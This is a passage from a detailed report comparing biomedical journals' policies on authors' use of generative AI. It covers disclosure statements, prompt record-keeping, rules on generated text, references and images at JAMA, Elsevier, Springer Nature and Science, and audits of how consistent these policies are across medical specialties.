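| ICMJE, January 2026 | Disclose, read literally | Disclose | Disclose |
| Elsevier, June 2026 | Exempt | Disclose | Disclose |
| PLOS, 2026 | Exempt | Disclose if the tool revised content | Disclose |
| BMJ, October 2026 | Disclose, read literally | Disclose | Disclose |
| Wiley, August 2026 | Exempt | Disclose if the edit is substantial | Disclose |
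| Oxford, September 2026 | Exempt under the April wording | Disclose if the use is significant | Disclose |

All six rules require authors to disclose the drafted sentence, though disclosure would not necessarily make it acceptable. Elsevier's list of inappropriate uses includes generating sections of a manuscript without a genuine intellectual contribution from the author. The rules differ on whether the corrected sentence must be disclosed, but the difference matters little because a reader loses nothing by not knowing that a tool fixed a verb. The restructured sentence matters more, and authors have to decide for themselves whether the change counts as "substantial" or "significant".

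### A model disclosure statement

Elsevier offers a template in which authors name the tool, give their reason for using it, and declare that they reviewed and edited the content as needed and take full responsibility for it. The template is quick to complete, but the answers can be vague. "To improve readability" could describe a few changed words or a rewritten paper, and the sentence about review is the same in every article. Matsubara makes a similar complaint about "linguistic editing", which can mean accepting one word from the tool or letting it revise most of the manuscript.

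A fuller statement for the heart failure study might read:

> A.B. used ChatGPT (GPT-5, OpenAI) between March 3 and March 20, 2026, to translate the Abstract from Portuguese and to restructure the second paragraph of the Discussion. The tool did not generate data, interpretations or references. C.D., who is fluent in both languages, checked the translation against the original. A.B. compared the revised paragraph with the previous draft and the results. We have kept the prompts, outputs and earlier drafts and can provide them to the editor. All authors take full responsibility for the article.

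If the team also used AI in the study itself, the Methods would need a separate passage:

> We used ChatGPT (GPT-5, OpenAI) on February 10, 2026, to write the R code for the readmission analysis. C.D. reviewed the code line by line and reproduced the main result with independently written code. The supplement contains the final code and the prompts.

The initials show the editor whom to ask. Models differ and online services change, so a reader who later learns of a fault in one version needs the tool, version and dates to tell whether it might affect the paper. These details also help another team try to repeat the analysis.

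The task and the passage are probably the most useful elements of a disclosure. An editor or reviewer who knows them can read that passage with extra care, for instance by checking whether the translated abstract claims more than the results support. At the August 2026 panel, Mark Glickman similarly said that editors have little basis for interpreting a bare statement that authors used AI. The sentence about what the tool did not do narrows the claim further. Matsubara included one in his paper, along with the prompt he used, "edit only grave errors, while preserving my writing style".

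A reader cannot confirm that C.D. checked the translation, but an editor can ask to see the drafts, and a named check is easier to question than a general assurance of review. The reproduced analysis in the Methods is stronger evidence because another researcher can run the published code. The final sentence cannot be checked, but it records that the authors accept accountability for the work, a requirement of authorship that AI tools cannot meet.

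Publishers require the disclosure statement in different places. Elsevier puts it before the references, and BMJ puts it in the contributor section. A journal that follows ICMJE would expect it in the acknowledgments, along with a description of the AI use in the cover letter. A paper rejected by one journal and sent to another may therefore need its disclosure moved.

### Should authors keep every prompt?

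The model statement is written for authors who still have their prompts. An audience member at the August 2026 panel no longer had theirs. They had consulted many AI systems in about a hundred exchanges while formulating the models in their research, and could no longer reconstruct what they had asked each one.

The editors disagreed about how much such an author should disclose. Paul Albert of *Statistics in Medicine* recommended describing the broad pattern openly instead of attempting an impossible reconstruction. Minge Xie agreed that editors need to understand the process and AI's role in the methods, but do not need an extensive file of prompts. Yulin Hswen, an associate editor at *JAMA*, which asks for detailed disclosure, considered the tool, version, prompts, dates and role in the research essential for evaluating and reproducing the work.

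Glickman raised a statistical reason to care about the number of attempts. If researchers try many analyses and report the one they prefer after seeing the results, the usual p-values and confidence intervals will make the finding look more certain than it is, because they are calculated as if the researchers had chosen the analysis in advance. Trying several AI models and keeping the most attractive answer can have the same effect. Readers would need to know roughly how many options the authors explored and how they chose among them, even if nobody can recover the prompts.

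Yan and colleagues conclude that authors should preserve specific records when feasible, but that an honest summary may be more informative than an incomplete set of prompts. That seems right for long conversations. Hswen's standard suits cases where the prompt is effectively part of the method. If researchers use the same prompt to have an LLM extract the diagnosis from each of 5,000 patient records, the prompt defines the measurement, and omitting it leaves the methods incomplete. Even the exact prompt may not reproduce the result, since an LLM can answer the same question differently and companies withdraw old models, but it lets readers see what the researchers asked for.

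Elsevier recommends that authors keep a record, separate from what they publish, of the tools and models they used and how they used them. This record may include logs, prompts, outputs and tracked changes, and Elsevier expects authors to be able to produce documentation if an editor asks. BMJ suggests that authors consider giving the editor a summary of the input, the output and how they reviewed it. Keeping records private also avoids exposing unpublished ideas or patient details that whole conversations may contain.

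Authors have to start these records before they know what the paper will say. Only 36% of the researchers Oxford surveyed were recording their AI use as they worked. In *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* (December 3, 2026), Trattner argues that journals ask whether researchers used AI but not which choices it shaped, although AI systems now help decide what to study. Trattner proposes a short record, kept during the work, that would let others check those choices. For the audience member with a hundred exchanges, such a record might have noted each formulation an AI system suggested, whether the team adopted it and why. It would be much shorter than a transcript, and a reviewer would learn more from it about how the team arrived at its model.

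## Which generated text and images do journals restrict?

Medical journals restrict some AI-generated content even when authors disclose it, mainly writing that should express a person's own judgment, such as an opinion article, and images that serve as evidence, such as a photograph of tissue. The details vary by publisher, and several publishers rewrote their rules in 2026.

### Science bans generated text, then permits it

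The journal *Science* at first banned almost all AI-generated content. Thorp's January 2023 editorial barred generated text, figures, images and graphics, according to a passage quoted in *ChatGPT can't be an author, scientific journal editors and publishers say* in Becker's Hospital Review.

Besides his arguments about originality and accountability, Thorp worried about how much generated text would get past reviewers. Asia News Network's *Chinese academic journal bans listing AI chatbot as co-author* quotes him citing a study in which academic reviewers caught only 63% of the abstracts that ChatGPT had written. The figure supports his worry but is weaker support for the ban, because if reviewers miss more than a third of generated abstracts, editors will also miss many authors who break the rule. The ban will then mostly restrain honest authors.

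The Science journals reversed the policy on November 16, 2023. Authors could use AI to help write or present a manuscript if they said so in the cover letter and the acknowledgments, according to Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* (2023). They also had to disclose the tool, its version and the full prompt. The journals had always allowed authors to use AI in their research if they described it in the Methods.

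Thorp and Valda Vinson, the executive editor, explained that they had started with a "very restrictive stance" because they thought it prudent to wait until it was clearer which uses scientists would accept. By November, ICMJE, WAME and the Council of Science Editors had all changed their policies, and Science followed. Their reasons concerned opinion among scientists and editors, and they cited no new evidence that generated text had become more reliable or easier to detect.

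Disclosure also weakens Thorp's original argument that generated text is plagiarized from ChatGPT. Plagiarism means presenting someone else's words as one's own, and an author who names the tool and supplies the prompt does not do this. The argument from accountability still held, because the new policy made authors responsible for the work's accuracy and for checking it for plagiarism and bias.

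Science has since relaxed its rules further. In a January 1, 2026 editorial quoted in Simanaitis's *Resisting A.I. Slop* (2026), Thorp wrote that authors may use LLMs without disclosure to make their text clearer or to help gather references, but must declare AI use in drafting. Manusights' *Science (AAAS) AI Policy*, describing the rules as of October 2026, adds that authors must also declare AI use in translation and give the model's name and version in the acknowledgments. The summary no longer mentions the full prompt.

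NEJM AI, a journal about AI in medicine from the publisher of the New England Journal of Medicine, encouraged authors to use LLMs from the start. According to Manusights, its current pages no longer encourage authors to use AI, and they require disclosure using the same ICMJE-based policy wording as the flagship journal.

The two journals started with very different rules but now have similar ones. Both let authors draft text with an LLM if they disclose it and take responsibility for the text. Science has become the more lenient of the two on light editing, because it explicitly exempts improvements to clarity and ICMJE does not. Most other publishers also allow LLM use with disclosure, according to MIT Communication Lab (2023, updated November 2026).

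### JAMA's rules for each type of content

The JAMA Network, the American Medical Association's group of journals, permits most uses of AI in research papers but prohibits its use for certain kinds of writing and images. It published its current guidance on August 10, 2026, according to *2026 AI Guidelines from JAMA* (2026), a summary by Editage, which sells editing services to researchers. The table combines that summary with RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026), a notice for rheumatologists.

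| Use | JAMA Network rule, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Grammar and spelling checks | Allowed without disclosure |
| Preparing a research manuscript, translation, literature searches | Allowed with disclosure in the acknowledgments |
| Research use | Allowed with a full description in the Methods |
| Charts of the study's results | Allowed if the figure legend names the software and version |
| References | Barred or discouraged; accounts differ |
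| Opinion articles, letters to the editor, online comments | AI drafting barred |
| Replies to reviewers and editors | AI drafting barred |
| Clinical images, illustrations, video and audio | Barred unless part of a disclosed research method |

RheumNow reports two trends behind the new restrictions. Editors had received more manuscripts with inaccurate or nonexistent references, some of which credited real authors with papers they never wrote. They had also noticed a surge of opinion pieces and letters, often from people with no expertise in the topic, and presumed that AI had helped draft them. RheumNow gives no figures for the surge.

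At the August 2026 panel, Jun Yan warned that other authors may copy a fabricated reference from a published paper into their own, which makes the nonexistent study look better established. Minge Xie had rejected a manuscript after finding one such reference.

Accounts differ on whether JAMA forbids using AI for references or only advises against it. Yan and colleagues report that Yulin Hswen, the JAMA associate editor on the panel, described it as "discouraged". RheumNow says authors must not use AI to generate or format references. Editage agrees and adds that the new guidance prohibits some uses that were previously discouraged.

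Hswen may have been describing the earlier rule, since the panel met on August 2, eight days before JAMA published the guidance. The two summaries came out afterward and agree with each other, so a ban is more likely to be the current rule. This evidence is imperfect because both summaries are secondhand and RheumNow's author disclosed using AI to research and organize the notice. Authors can satisfy either version by using a standard reference manager, which JAMA recommends according to RheumNow, with any generative features turned off.

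Other publishers let authors use AI to find references. Science doesn't require authors to declare this use. Elsevier requires authors to check and declare the references AI suggests, and warns in *Generative AI policies for journals* that fabricated references may lead to rejection. There is a case for a ban, because a busy editor can't look up every reference in every submission, even though anyone can check whether a single reference exists. The ban on formatting is also reasonable, since an LLM asked to tidy a correct list may change a year or a word in a title without anyone noticing.

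The restriction on opinion articles and letters has a different basis. RheumNow says that JAMA gives priority to human insight in these formats. A letter usually contains no new data, so its value depends on whether the writer understands the subject and has noticed something others missed. In a clinical trial report, by contrast, readers can judge the design and data separately from the prose.

Replies to reviewers raise a similar concern, because they show an editor whether the authors understand their methods well enough to defend them. Confidentiality may be another reason to restrict AI-drafted replies. An author using a chatbot to draft a reply will usually paste in the reviewers' comments, and RheumNow reports that JAMA does not allow anyone to enter those comments into an external AI tool.

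### Springer Nature's rules by level of risk

Springer Nature, which publishes Nature and many medical journals, announced a different approach on September 10, 2026. Its framework sorts uses of AI by how far they affect scholarly judgment, and the same three levels apply to authors, reviewers and editors. *AI guidance for researchers, editors and reviewers*, the publisher's own page as it stood in November 2026, describes them:

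- Green uses help with expression, organization or efficiency and add no new intellectual content. Examples include polishing language, suggesting a structure for the manuscript and removing duplicate records from a dataset. Springer Nature permits these.
- Amber uses may influence how authors interpret or present their findings. Examples include recommending a statistical test, comparing results with earlier studies and extensive writing support. Springer Nature permits them if people check the output, keep control and disclose the use.
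- Red uses replace accountable human judgment, hide the role of AI or breach confidentiality. Examples include inventing data or citations and delegating peer review to an LLM. Springer Nature does not permit these.

Some of the examples are hard to classify. "Data cleaning" is green, although it can change the result of a medical study. A systolic blood pressure of 260 might be a typing error or a patient in danger, so deleting it is a scientific decision. Springer Nature expects green uses to be reversible and verifiable, so authors should probably treat automatic deletion as amber unless they can review and undo every change. Comparing methodological options is also green, while recommending a statistical test is amber, but a chatbot asked to compare two tests will often recommend one.

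Springer Nature's framework does not permit "using AI to generate conclusions", according to the publisher's press release, *Springer Nature launches updated AI policies and guidance*. Research Information's *Springer Nature launches framework on use of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the rule in the same terms.

The policy itself is narrower than the press release. *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026), an August summary for one of the publisher's journals, places generating hypotheses, analyses or conclusions in the red level when authors present them "as human-derived". Under that wording the offense is concealment, so authors might be able to publish a conclusion that an LLM suggested if they say where it came from. The same document says that AI "must not determine conclusions". The two statements are compatible if an LLM may propose a conclusion and the authors decide whether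 the evidence supports it. An author who read only the press release would probably think that even a disclosed suggestion was prohibited.

Springer Nature also became stricter about disclosing light editing, even though it considers this low risk. In April 2025, its authors did not have to declare AI help with grammar, style and readability in text they had written, according to *Here’s what the publishers exactly said about AI use*, a collection of policies from the University of Edinburgh's Usher Institute. The November 2026 page says they should declare it, while the table of risk levels says only that disclosure of green uses "enhances trust and transparency".

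### A letter from an expert who writes in a second language

JAMA's rules depend on what the author is writing, while Springer Nature's depend on how much the AI contributes. Suppose a kidney specialist in Seoul notices that a drug trial excluded patients who started dialysis in the first month, which could make the drug look safer than it is. She reads medical English easily but writes it slowly, so she outlines her argument in Korean notes and asks an LLM to turn them into a 400-word letter to the editor in English.

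If the trial appeared in a JAMA Network journal, she could not submit that letter, even with full disclosure, because the LLM drafted it and JAMA bars AI drafting of letters. She could write the letter in English herself and run a grammar check, which needs no disclosure. She might also write it in Korean and have an LLM translate it. JAMA allows translation with disclosure, and translating a finished letter is arguably not drafting one. But neither RheumNow nor Editage says which rule would apply, so she would have to ask the editor.

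At a Springer Nature journal, the LLM's help would probably count as extensive writing support, an amber use. She could submit the letter if she checked it and disclosed the tool. An LLM might turn her careful point about excluded patients into an accusation that the researchers hid deaths, but she knows the subject and would probably notice this when checking.

Suppose someone who knows nothing about kidney disease uploads the same trial, asks an LLM to find a flaw and submits its answer as a letter. JAMA's rule excludes this letter for the same reason it excludes the specialist's. Under Springer Nature's framework, presenting the LLM's criticism as one's own is a red use. If the writer discloses that the criticism came from an LLM, the editor still has to decide whether the letter shows any human judgment.

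Springer Nature's approach gives the specialist a better result, because she supplied the expertise and the journal's readers would benefit from her point. JAMA's approach is easier to apply. Authors know whether they are writing a letter and whether an LLM drafted it, but they may not know whether the LLM influenced their reasoning enough to matter. An editor who receives two fluent letters also can't tell from the text which writer had the idea. Both approaches rely on authors to be honest.

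The simple ban mostly burdens researchers who write English as a second language, and a narrower one could spare them. JAMA could let authors use an LLM to translate or edit a letter they had written in full, and ask them to keep the original in case the editor wanted to see it. The specialist would have to write out her argument in Korean instead of relying on notes, which seems a reasonable amount of work for a letter. This rule would do little to stop people willing to lie about how they wrote their letters.

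If the specialist is instead reporting her own trial, JAMA allows AI help in preparing the manuscript, apparently including the discussion section, if she discloses it and verifies the result. Springer Nature would look at what the LLM contributed to the interpretation, and would object if the LLM had determined the conclusion. A weakness of rules based only on article type is that they can restrict a letter about a trial more tightly than the interpretation of the trial itself, even though a mistaken conclusion in a trial report can affect how doctors treat patients.

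### Why a generated slide differs from a generated flow chart

Until 2026, Elsevier treated nearly all generated images alike. In April 2025, according to the Usher Institute's collection, Elsevier barred authors from using generative AI to create or alter any image in a manuscript unless AI was part of the research method. The June 2026 policy distinguishes between images by their purpose in the article.

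Explanatory images show a concept or process. They include flow charts, timelines, decision trees and schematic drawings. Authors may create them with AI if they check them and disclose the tool in both the caption and the general declaration.

Authors may use AI to make data visualizations, such as plots and heat maps, only if the image comes directly from the underlying data by a method that others can reproduce. For example, an LLM can write code that plots the dataset, and another researcher can run the same code. Asking an image generator to draw a bar chart with "about a 30% improvement" would not qualify, even if the bars were the right height.

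Primary research images, such as X-rays, photographs of patients and microscope images, record what researchers observed. Elsevier does not let authors create or alter these images with AI. This includes adjusting brightness, contrast or color balance, and authors must use established image-processing software for those changes.

Histology slides, which are thin sections of tissue viewed under a microscope, illustrate the difference between the first and last categories. When researchers publish a photograph of a slide to show that a drug reduced scarring in the liver, the photograph is part of their evidence. A pathologist can examine the cells and disagree with the researchers' interpretation. A generated image may look just as convincing, but it doesn't show any patient's liver, and it can't be corrected because there is no tissue to compare it with.

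A generated flow chart usually repeats information that appears elsewhere in the paper. If the chart shows a blood test before a biopsy and the Methods give the opposite order, a reader can spot the mistake and the journal can correct it. Zhang explains Elsevier's rule in much the same way, saying that a conceptual diagram is different from an image that represents research evidence. At the August 2026 panel, Hswen likewise opposed generated or AI-enhanced images of human specimens, cells and tissues because they may misrepresent the evidence.

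AI-generated evidence may also be hard to detect. In *Journal editors weigh in on AI in science publishing* (2023), the biochemist Roger Colbran warned that new tools could synthesize raw image data, including micrographs and blots (images that show which proteins are present in a sample), and he thought the image checks journals then used might miss them. Conventional fraud often leaves traces, such as the same group of cells copied into two places, but a generated image may contain no copied parts.

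Most clinical trial reports include a flow chart showing how many people enrolled, received each treatment and dropped out. Elsevier lists flow charts as explanatory images, but these numbers are results, and an image generator can easily garble them. Authors would be safer treating such a chart as a data visualization and drawing it from the trial's records.

Some legitimate research also depends on generated images. Researchers might test whether pathologists can distinguish real slides from synthetic ones, or use AI to reconstruct a clearer scan from incomplete measurements. Elsevier and JAMA both allow this when AI is part of the research method and the authors describe it. Synthetic data can also protect patients' privacy, as an audience member at the panel pointed out. Hswen's conditions were that researchers disclose the synthetic data, compare them with relevant real data and show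 that they suit the purpose. A synthetic slide that meets these conditions does not deceive readers, because it is identified as synthetic in the caption and Methods.

### Does Springer Nature still ban generated images?

Springer Nature's ban dates from June 7, 2023, when Nature announced that it would not publish images, illustrations or videos created with generative AI, as reported in Artnet News' *Scientific Journal ‘Nature’ Says No to Publishing A.I.-Generated Images and Videos*. Its editors raised the question of consent and said that such images made transparency, verification and attribution difficult. Nature continued to accept text written with LLMs if authors documented it.

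Springer Nature still says "Generally no" to generative AI images on its guidance page, with a limited range of exceptions. The ban covers photographs, video, scientific diagrams and cartoons, but not tables, flow charts or simple graphs that contain no images. The September 2026 framework could give the impression that this ban has gone, because the only image example in its red level is "creating photorealistic images (deepfakes)".

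In April 2025, the exceptions included images from agencies under contract with Springer Nature and images in articles specifically about AI. A third exception covered images made with tools built on specific sets of scientific data that others could attribute and verify. Authors had to label every such image as AI-generated.

Science kept its restrictions on generated images when it lifted its ban on generated text. As of October 2026, authors still needed explicit permission from the editors to publish a generated image. Thorp put the rule more strongly in a January editorial, writing that authors could not create figures with AI. Science lets authors use AI to edit or format charts of their research data if they declare it.

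| Generated image | Elsevier, June 2026 | JAMA Network, August 2026 | Springer Nature, November 2026 | Science, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow chart of a procedure | Yes, with disclosure | Unclear | Outside the image ban | Only with permission |
| Drawing of a diseased heart valve | Yes, if schematic, with disclosure | No, if it counts as a clinical illustration | Generally no | Only with permission |
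| Chart of the study's data | Yes, if reproducible | Yes, with disclosure | Simple graphs are outside the image ban | AI may edit or format it, with disclosure |
| Histology slide presented as a patient's tissue | No | No | No | No |

All four publishers reject the false histology slide because it would be fabricated evidence. They disagree most about the schematic drawing of a heart valve. Elsevier allows AI to help make it because it explains the valve to readers and isn't presented as an image of a real patient. Springer Nature generally refuses it because its ban on generated images covers scientific diagrams.

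The disagreement probably reflects different concerns. Elsevier's categories mainly protect evidence, and a schematic drawing isn't evidence. Springer Nature's ban also rests on copyright, which affects a drawing as much as a photograph. In its April 2025 policy, the publisher said that legal questions about generated images remained largely unresolved. Science gave a related reason in November 2023, saying that its position might change as copyright law and industry standards developed. Neither publisher applies this caution consistently, since both accept text written with the help of LLMs, which also learn from copyrighted works.

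Elsevier's copyright rules bar authors from using general-purpose image generators for a graphical abstract, the small picture that summarizes an article. Authors are supposed to use dedicated scientific illustration tools, such as BioRender, because their icons come with clear licensing terms. An author could generate a schematic drawing of a heart valve for a figure inside the article, but would have to redraw it with a dedicated tool for the graphical abstract. Generated cover art needs permission from both the editor and the publisher.

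According to RheumNow, JAMA lets authors change the brightness or contrast of a clinical image uniformly or replace its background with a solid color. They must name the software and its version and keep the unedited original for the editors to review. A uniform change affects a tumor and the tissue around it equally. An AI tool that sharpens a blurry scan might add detail that the scanner never recorded, which a doctor reading the article could mistake for part of the patient's disease.

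## How consistent are the rules across biomedical journals?

Medical journals agree almost completely that an AI tool cannot be an author and that authors must disclose AI use. They agree much less on whether authors may use AI to generate text and images. The evidence comes from policy audits, in which researchers code the published policies of a sample of journals at one date. They usually record whether each policy allows a use, prohibits it or does not mention it. This reduces long policies to numbers that readers can compare, but two teams can code the same policy differently, so some of the apparent disagreement between journals may come from differences in coding.

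### The baseline in 2023

For *Publishers’ and journals’ instructions to authors on use of generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Ganjavi, Eppler and colleagues searched the websites of the 100 largest academic publishers and 100 highly cited journals in May 2023 and again on October 8 and 9. Two reviewers collected the data independently, and a third resolved their differences.

By October, 87 of the journals had guidance on generative AI, but only 24 of the 100 publishers did. The publisher figure understates how common guidance was because it counts Springer, with 3,763 journals, the same as presses with fewer than 80. It also includes about 30 publishers that may be predatory, meaning that they take authors' fees for counterfeit journals. Together, the 24 publishers with guidance produced about 17,000 of the 100 publishers' 28,060 journals, or 61%.

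Of the 87 journals with guidance, 85 addressed AI authorship, and all 85 barred it. All but one required authors to report AI use in some form; the exception, *Science*, banned generated text outright at the time. Journals differed on where authors should report AI use: 56 named the Methods, 43 the acknowledgments, 17 the cover letter and 13 a new section, with some naming more than one place. The results for medical journals were similar, and 44 of the 51 in the sample had guidance.

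Ganjavi and colleagues also compared journals' rules with those of their publishers. Among the 15 journals where both had rules, two conflicted with their publisher in May and 12 did by October. The number rose because Elsevier had added a section on generated images to its central policy and its leading journals had not yet updated their own pages. Authors at those journals could therefore find two different sets of rules from the same company.

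Authors could easily have missed the rules at nine journals, which had no guidance on their own sites and did not link to their publisher's policy.

In *Policies on artificial intelligence chatbots among academic publishers*, Bhavsar, Duffy and colleagues (2025) examined all 162 members of STM, the publishers' trade association. Between September and December 2023, two reviewers independently coded each policy, and a third checked the results. Of the 162 members, 56 (35%) had policies. None of the 56 allowed an AI tool to be an author, and 51 explicitly barred it. Twenty allowed AI-generated images, 9 prohibited them and 27 did not specify. The number that required disclosure is uncertain because the abstract gives 49 and the results section gives 46.

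The 35% figure is a poor estimate of how many publishers lacked rules, because STM's members include organizations that are not journal publishers in the ordinary sense, such as the Copyright Clearance Center and Crossref, which registers identifiers for articles. The reviewers also recorded no policy for a publisher that left the matter to its journals.

The audit, published in 2025, lists four complete bans, but the Science journals had ended theirs before the reviewers finished collecting their data.

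### Do higher-ranked journals have more guidance?

Both of those audits concentrated on large or prominent organizations. Yin, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence (GAI) usage guidelines for scholarly publishing*, also examined less prominent medical journals. Between July 24 and 30, 2024, they read the policies of the top 200 medical journals in SCImago's citation-based ranking and of a random sample of 140 from the roughly 7,000 ranked below them. At least two researchers searched each journal's website, and their agreement was high. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was between 0.85 and 0.91.

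Among the top journals, 95% gave authors some form of guidance, compared with 87% of the others. The gap looks small because these figures include journals that only refer authors to COPE, ICMJE or WAME. 80% of the top journals had their own or their publisher's rules, compared with about 52% of the others. A reference to ICMJE gives authors the basic rules but not the journal's own view of the details.

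Among the 140 lower-ranked journals, those with higher scores were more likely to have guidance. Yin and colleagues found no such relationship within the top 200, perhaps because nearly all of them had guidance. *Editors’ role in shaping the publishing environment and guiding authors* reports a similar pattern in a rougher count of 168 general medical journals, with guidance at 85% of journals in the top quarter of the rankings, 79% in the second and 70% in the third.

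Yin and colleagues suggest that lower-ranked journals may lack the resources or awareness to write guidance. The publisher may matter more than rank, since a journal without a large publisher has to write its own policy. The study's statistical models included rank, region and whether a journal covered general medicine or a specialty, but not its publisher, so differences by rank may partly reflect differences between publishers.

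Among journals with their own rules, the typical journal addressed five of seven topics, whether or not it was top-ranked. However, 33% of the top journals in this group covered data analysis, compared with only 17% of the others. Where the policies addressed a topic, they consistently allowed authors to use AI for language editing, required them to check its output and document its use, and barred them from listing it as an author. They differed on using AI to write the manuscript, analyze data and generate images.

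### Neurology and endocrinology

A research group at Oklahoma State University has since used a standard form to audit journals in several medical specialties. *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals* (Kirby, Calvert and colleagues, 2026) covered 100 leading neurology journals, and *Endorsement of artificial intelligence guidelines across leading endocrinology journals* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) covered 100 in endocrinology. In each audit, two investigators read the instructions for authors between November 2024 and July 2025 without seeing each other's answers, and a third settled disagreements. They also emailed journals that had no AI statement. The three neurology journals without one did not reply.

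The table counts only journals that mentioned AI.

| Policy | Neurology (97 of 100 journals) | Endocrinology (84 of 100 journals) |
|---|---|---|
| AI as an author | 97 prohibit | 78 prohibit, 6 do not say |
| Disclosure of AI use | 96 require, 1 does not | 79 require, 5 do not say |
| AI-assisted writing | 93 allow, 4 do not say | 64 allow, 1 prohibits, 19 do not say |
| Content generation | 77 allow, 16 prohibit, 4 do not say | 22 allow, 38 prohibit, 24 do not say |
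| Generated images | 37 allow, 39 prohibit, 21 do not say | 50 allow, 5 prohibit, 29 do not say |

Neurology and endocrinology journals agree on authorship and disclosure, but neurology journals appear much more willing to accept AI-generated text, and endocrinology journals much more willing to accept AI-generated images.

The same group's other audits found further variation. In *Artificial Intelligence Editorial Policies and Reporting Standards*, Major, Mahnken and colleagues read the policies of 100 orthopaedic and sports medicine journals on September 29, 2024. Ninety-four mentioned AI, with 87% allowing content generation and 64% allowing generated images. In *Evaluating AI guidelines in leading family medicine journals*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) read the policies of 40 journals between November 2024 and January 2025 and found that 47.5% allowed content generation and 50% allowed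 generated images.

Giusti, Filetti and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in oncology publishing*, audited 60 high-impact cancer journals between January and March 2025. As in neurology, nearly all (58) barred AI authorship and required disclosure. But Giusti and colleagues report that the journals' policies uniformly discouraged or prohibited using AI to generate content, which 77 neurology journals supposedly allowed a few months later. Springer Nature and Elsevier published 37 of the 60 cancer journals and 32 of the 100 neurology journals, so many journals in both samples followed the same publisher-wide policies.

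### Why do the image figures differ?

Some of the difference between neurology and endocrinology is probably real. The endocrinology audit included more lower-ranked journals because the field has fewer journals. Only 61 of its 100 journals were in the top quarter, compared with 97 in neurology. The endocrinology sample also contained more journals without rules, as the results of Yin and colleagues suggest it would.

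Lower rank can explain why more endocrinology journals had no rule on AI-generated images, but not why only 5 of the 55 with a rule prohibited them, compared with about half of the neurology journals with a rule. The subject matter doesn't explain the difference either, since journals in both fields publish scans and pictures of tissue, and there is no obvious reason for either group to be more lenient about fake ones.

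Publisher rules make the result more puzzling. Springer Nature and Elsevier published 43 of the endocrinology journals and only 32 of the neurology journals. In April 2025, during the audit, both publishers generally barred generated images, with a few exceptions. If journals had followed their publishers and the coders had recorded those rules as bans, endocrinology would have had more prohibitions than neurology. But the whole sample had just five prohibitions, so the coders must have recorded at least 38 of the 43 endocrinology journals as allowing generated images or having no stated rule.

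The two teams most likely read the same kind of wording differently. The options on the form were "yes", "no" and "not stated", and a ban with exceptions fits none of these well. Chen and colleagues describe Springer Nature and Elsevier as permitting generated images under certain conditions, but those conditions were the exceptions to each publisher's ban. A coder will answer "yes" if asking whether authors may ever publish a generated image, and "no" if asking about the general rule.

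Different pairs of investigators coded the neurology and endocrinology journals. Double coding catches mistakes and disagreements within a pair, but not any difference in how the two pairs interpreted the policies. If the neurology pair recorded all 32 Springer Nature and Elsevier journals as prohibiting AI-generated images, adopting the other interpretation would reduce their total from 39 prohibitions to 7, close to the 5 in endocrinology.

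Kirby and colleagues report no significant association between a journal's AI policies and its publisher. This counts against the explanation, because there should be an association if two publishers supplied most of the bans. However, their methods section describes tests for citation measures, rank and country, and does not mention publisher. The group has posted the raw data from both audits in the same online repository, so anyone could check this explanation by comparing how each pair coded the two publishers' journals.

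"Content generation" probably caused a similar problem. In 2023, *The Lancet* limited AI to improving the "readability and language" of the work. One coder might read such a rule as prohibiting content generation, while another might count rewriting a paragraph for readability as content generation and record it as allowed. The endocrinology coders recorded fewer permissions for text than the neurology coders but more for images, so they were not simply more generous.

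The results also depend on what each study counted, even for a question as simple as whether journals cite ICMJE, COPE or WAME. Kirby and colleagues, who looked for citations connected with AI, found that only 14 of the neurology journals cited ICMJE, 26 cited COPE and 10 cited WAME. Yin and colleagues found that about nine in ten top medical journals referred to at least one of the three, but they may have counted any statement that a journal follows these bodies.

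The audits are therefore good evidence on authorship and disclosure, where the questions are simple and several teams got nearly the same answers, but weak evidence that some specialties are more permissive than others about generated images. An author choosing between a neurology and an endocrinology journal would learn more from checking who publishes each one than from comparing the specialties.

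### Journals from the same publisher

Kelly, Neuner and Sabharwal conducted the most recent of these audits, *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026). In March and April 2026 they read the policies of 32 journals (25 orthopaedic and 7 general medical) from 12 publishers. One reviewer coded 41 items for each journal. A second reviewer independently recoded 12 of the items for 10 journals and agreed with the first 96% of the time (kappa 0.90).

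Of the 32 journals examined, 29 had a policy on generative AI, and 28 of those required disclosure. Fewer policies covered the uses most likely to damage the research itself: 66% covered figures and images, 48% covered checking AI-generated references, and 41% covered data analysis.

Five publishers had more than one journal in the sample, which let Kelly and colleagues compare policies within each company.

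| Publisher | Journals sampled | One central policy? | What the journals' policies did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsevier | 9 | Yes | All the same |
| Wolters Kluwer | 8 | No | 1 strict, 6 moderate, 1 had no policy |
| Wiley | 4 | Yes | 3 moderate, 1 had no policy |
| SAGE | 2 | Yes | Both the same |
| Springer Nature | 2 | Yes | Both the same |

Central policies seem to make journals more consistent. The evidence is reasonable for Elsevier but thin for SAGE and Springer Nature, which each had only two journals in the sample. A central policy doesn't always reach authors, since Kelly and colleagues could not identify a policy for one of the four Wiley journals. Another journal in the sample had moved to a new publisher but still displayed the old publisher's AI policy. As with the outdated Elsevier pages in 2023, this looks more like poor website maintenance than a disagreement about AI.

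The measure of strictness was also very broad. Of the 29 policies, 28 were rated "moderate," meaning that the journal allowed AI use with disclosure. These included the policies of *JAMA* and *The BMJ*, whose disclosure rules differ on grammar checks.

Kelly and colleagues found that only 22 of the 29 policies explicitly barred AI authorship, whereas Major and colleagues had found a ban at all 94 orthopaedic and sports medicine journals with an AI policy in 2024. It is unlikely that a quarter of the journals dropped such an uncontroversial rule. The samples differ, and Kelly and colleagues may have required more explicit wording. In 2023, Ganjavi and colleagues found that 87% of journals and 24% of publishers had a policy. Kelly and colleagues compare their own figure for journals, 91%, with the 24% for publishers. The share of journals with a policy has grown far less than this comparison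 suggests, at least among prominent journals.

### What audits cannot show

Auditors read journals' published AI policies, so they don't learn whether editors apply them. Giusti and colleagues found that only 21 of the 60 cancer journals stated any consequence for breaking their rules on AI, such as rejection or retraction.

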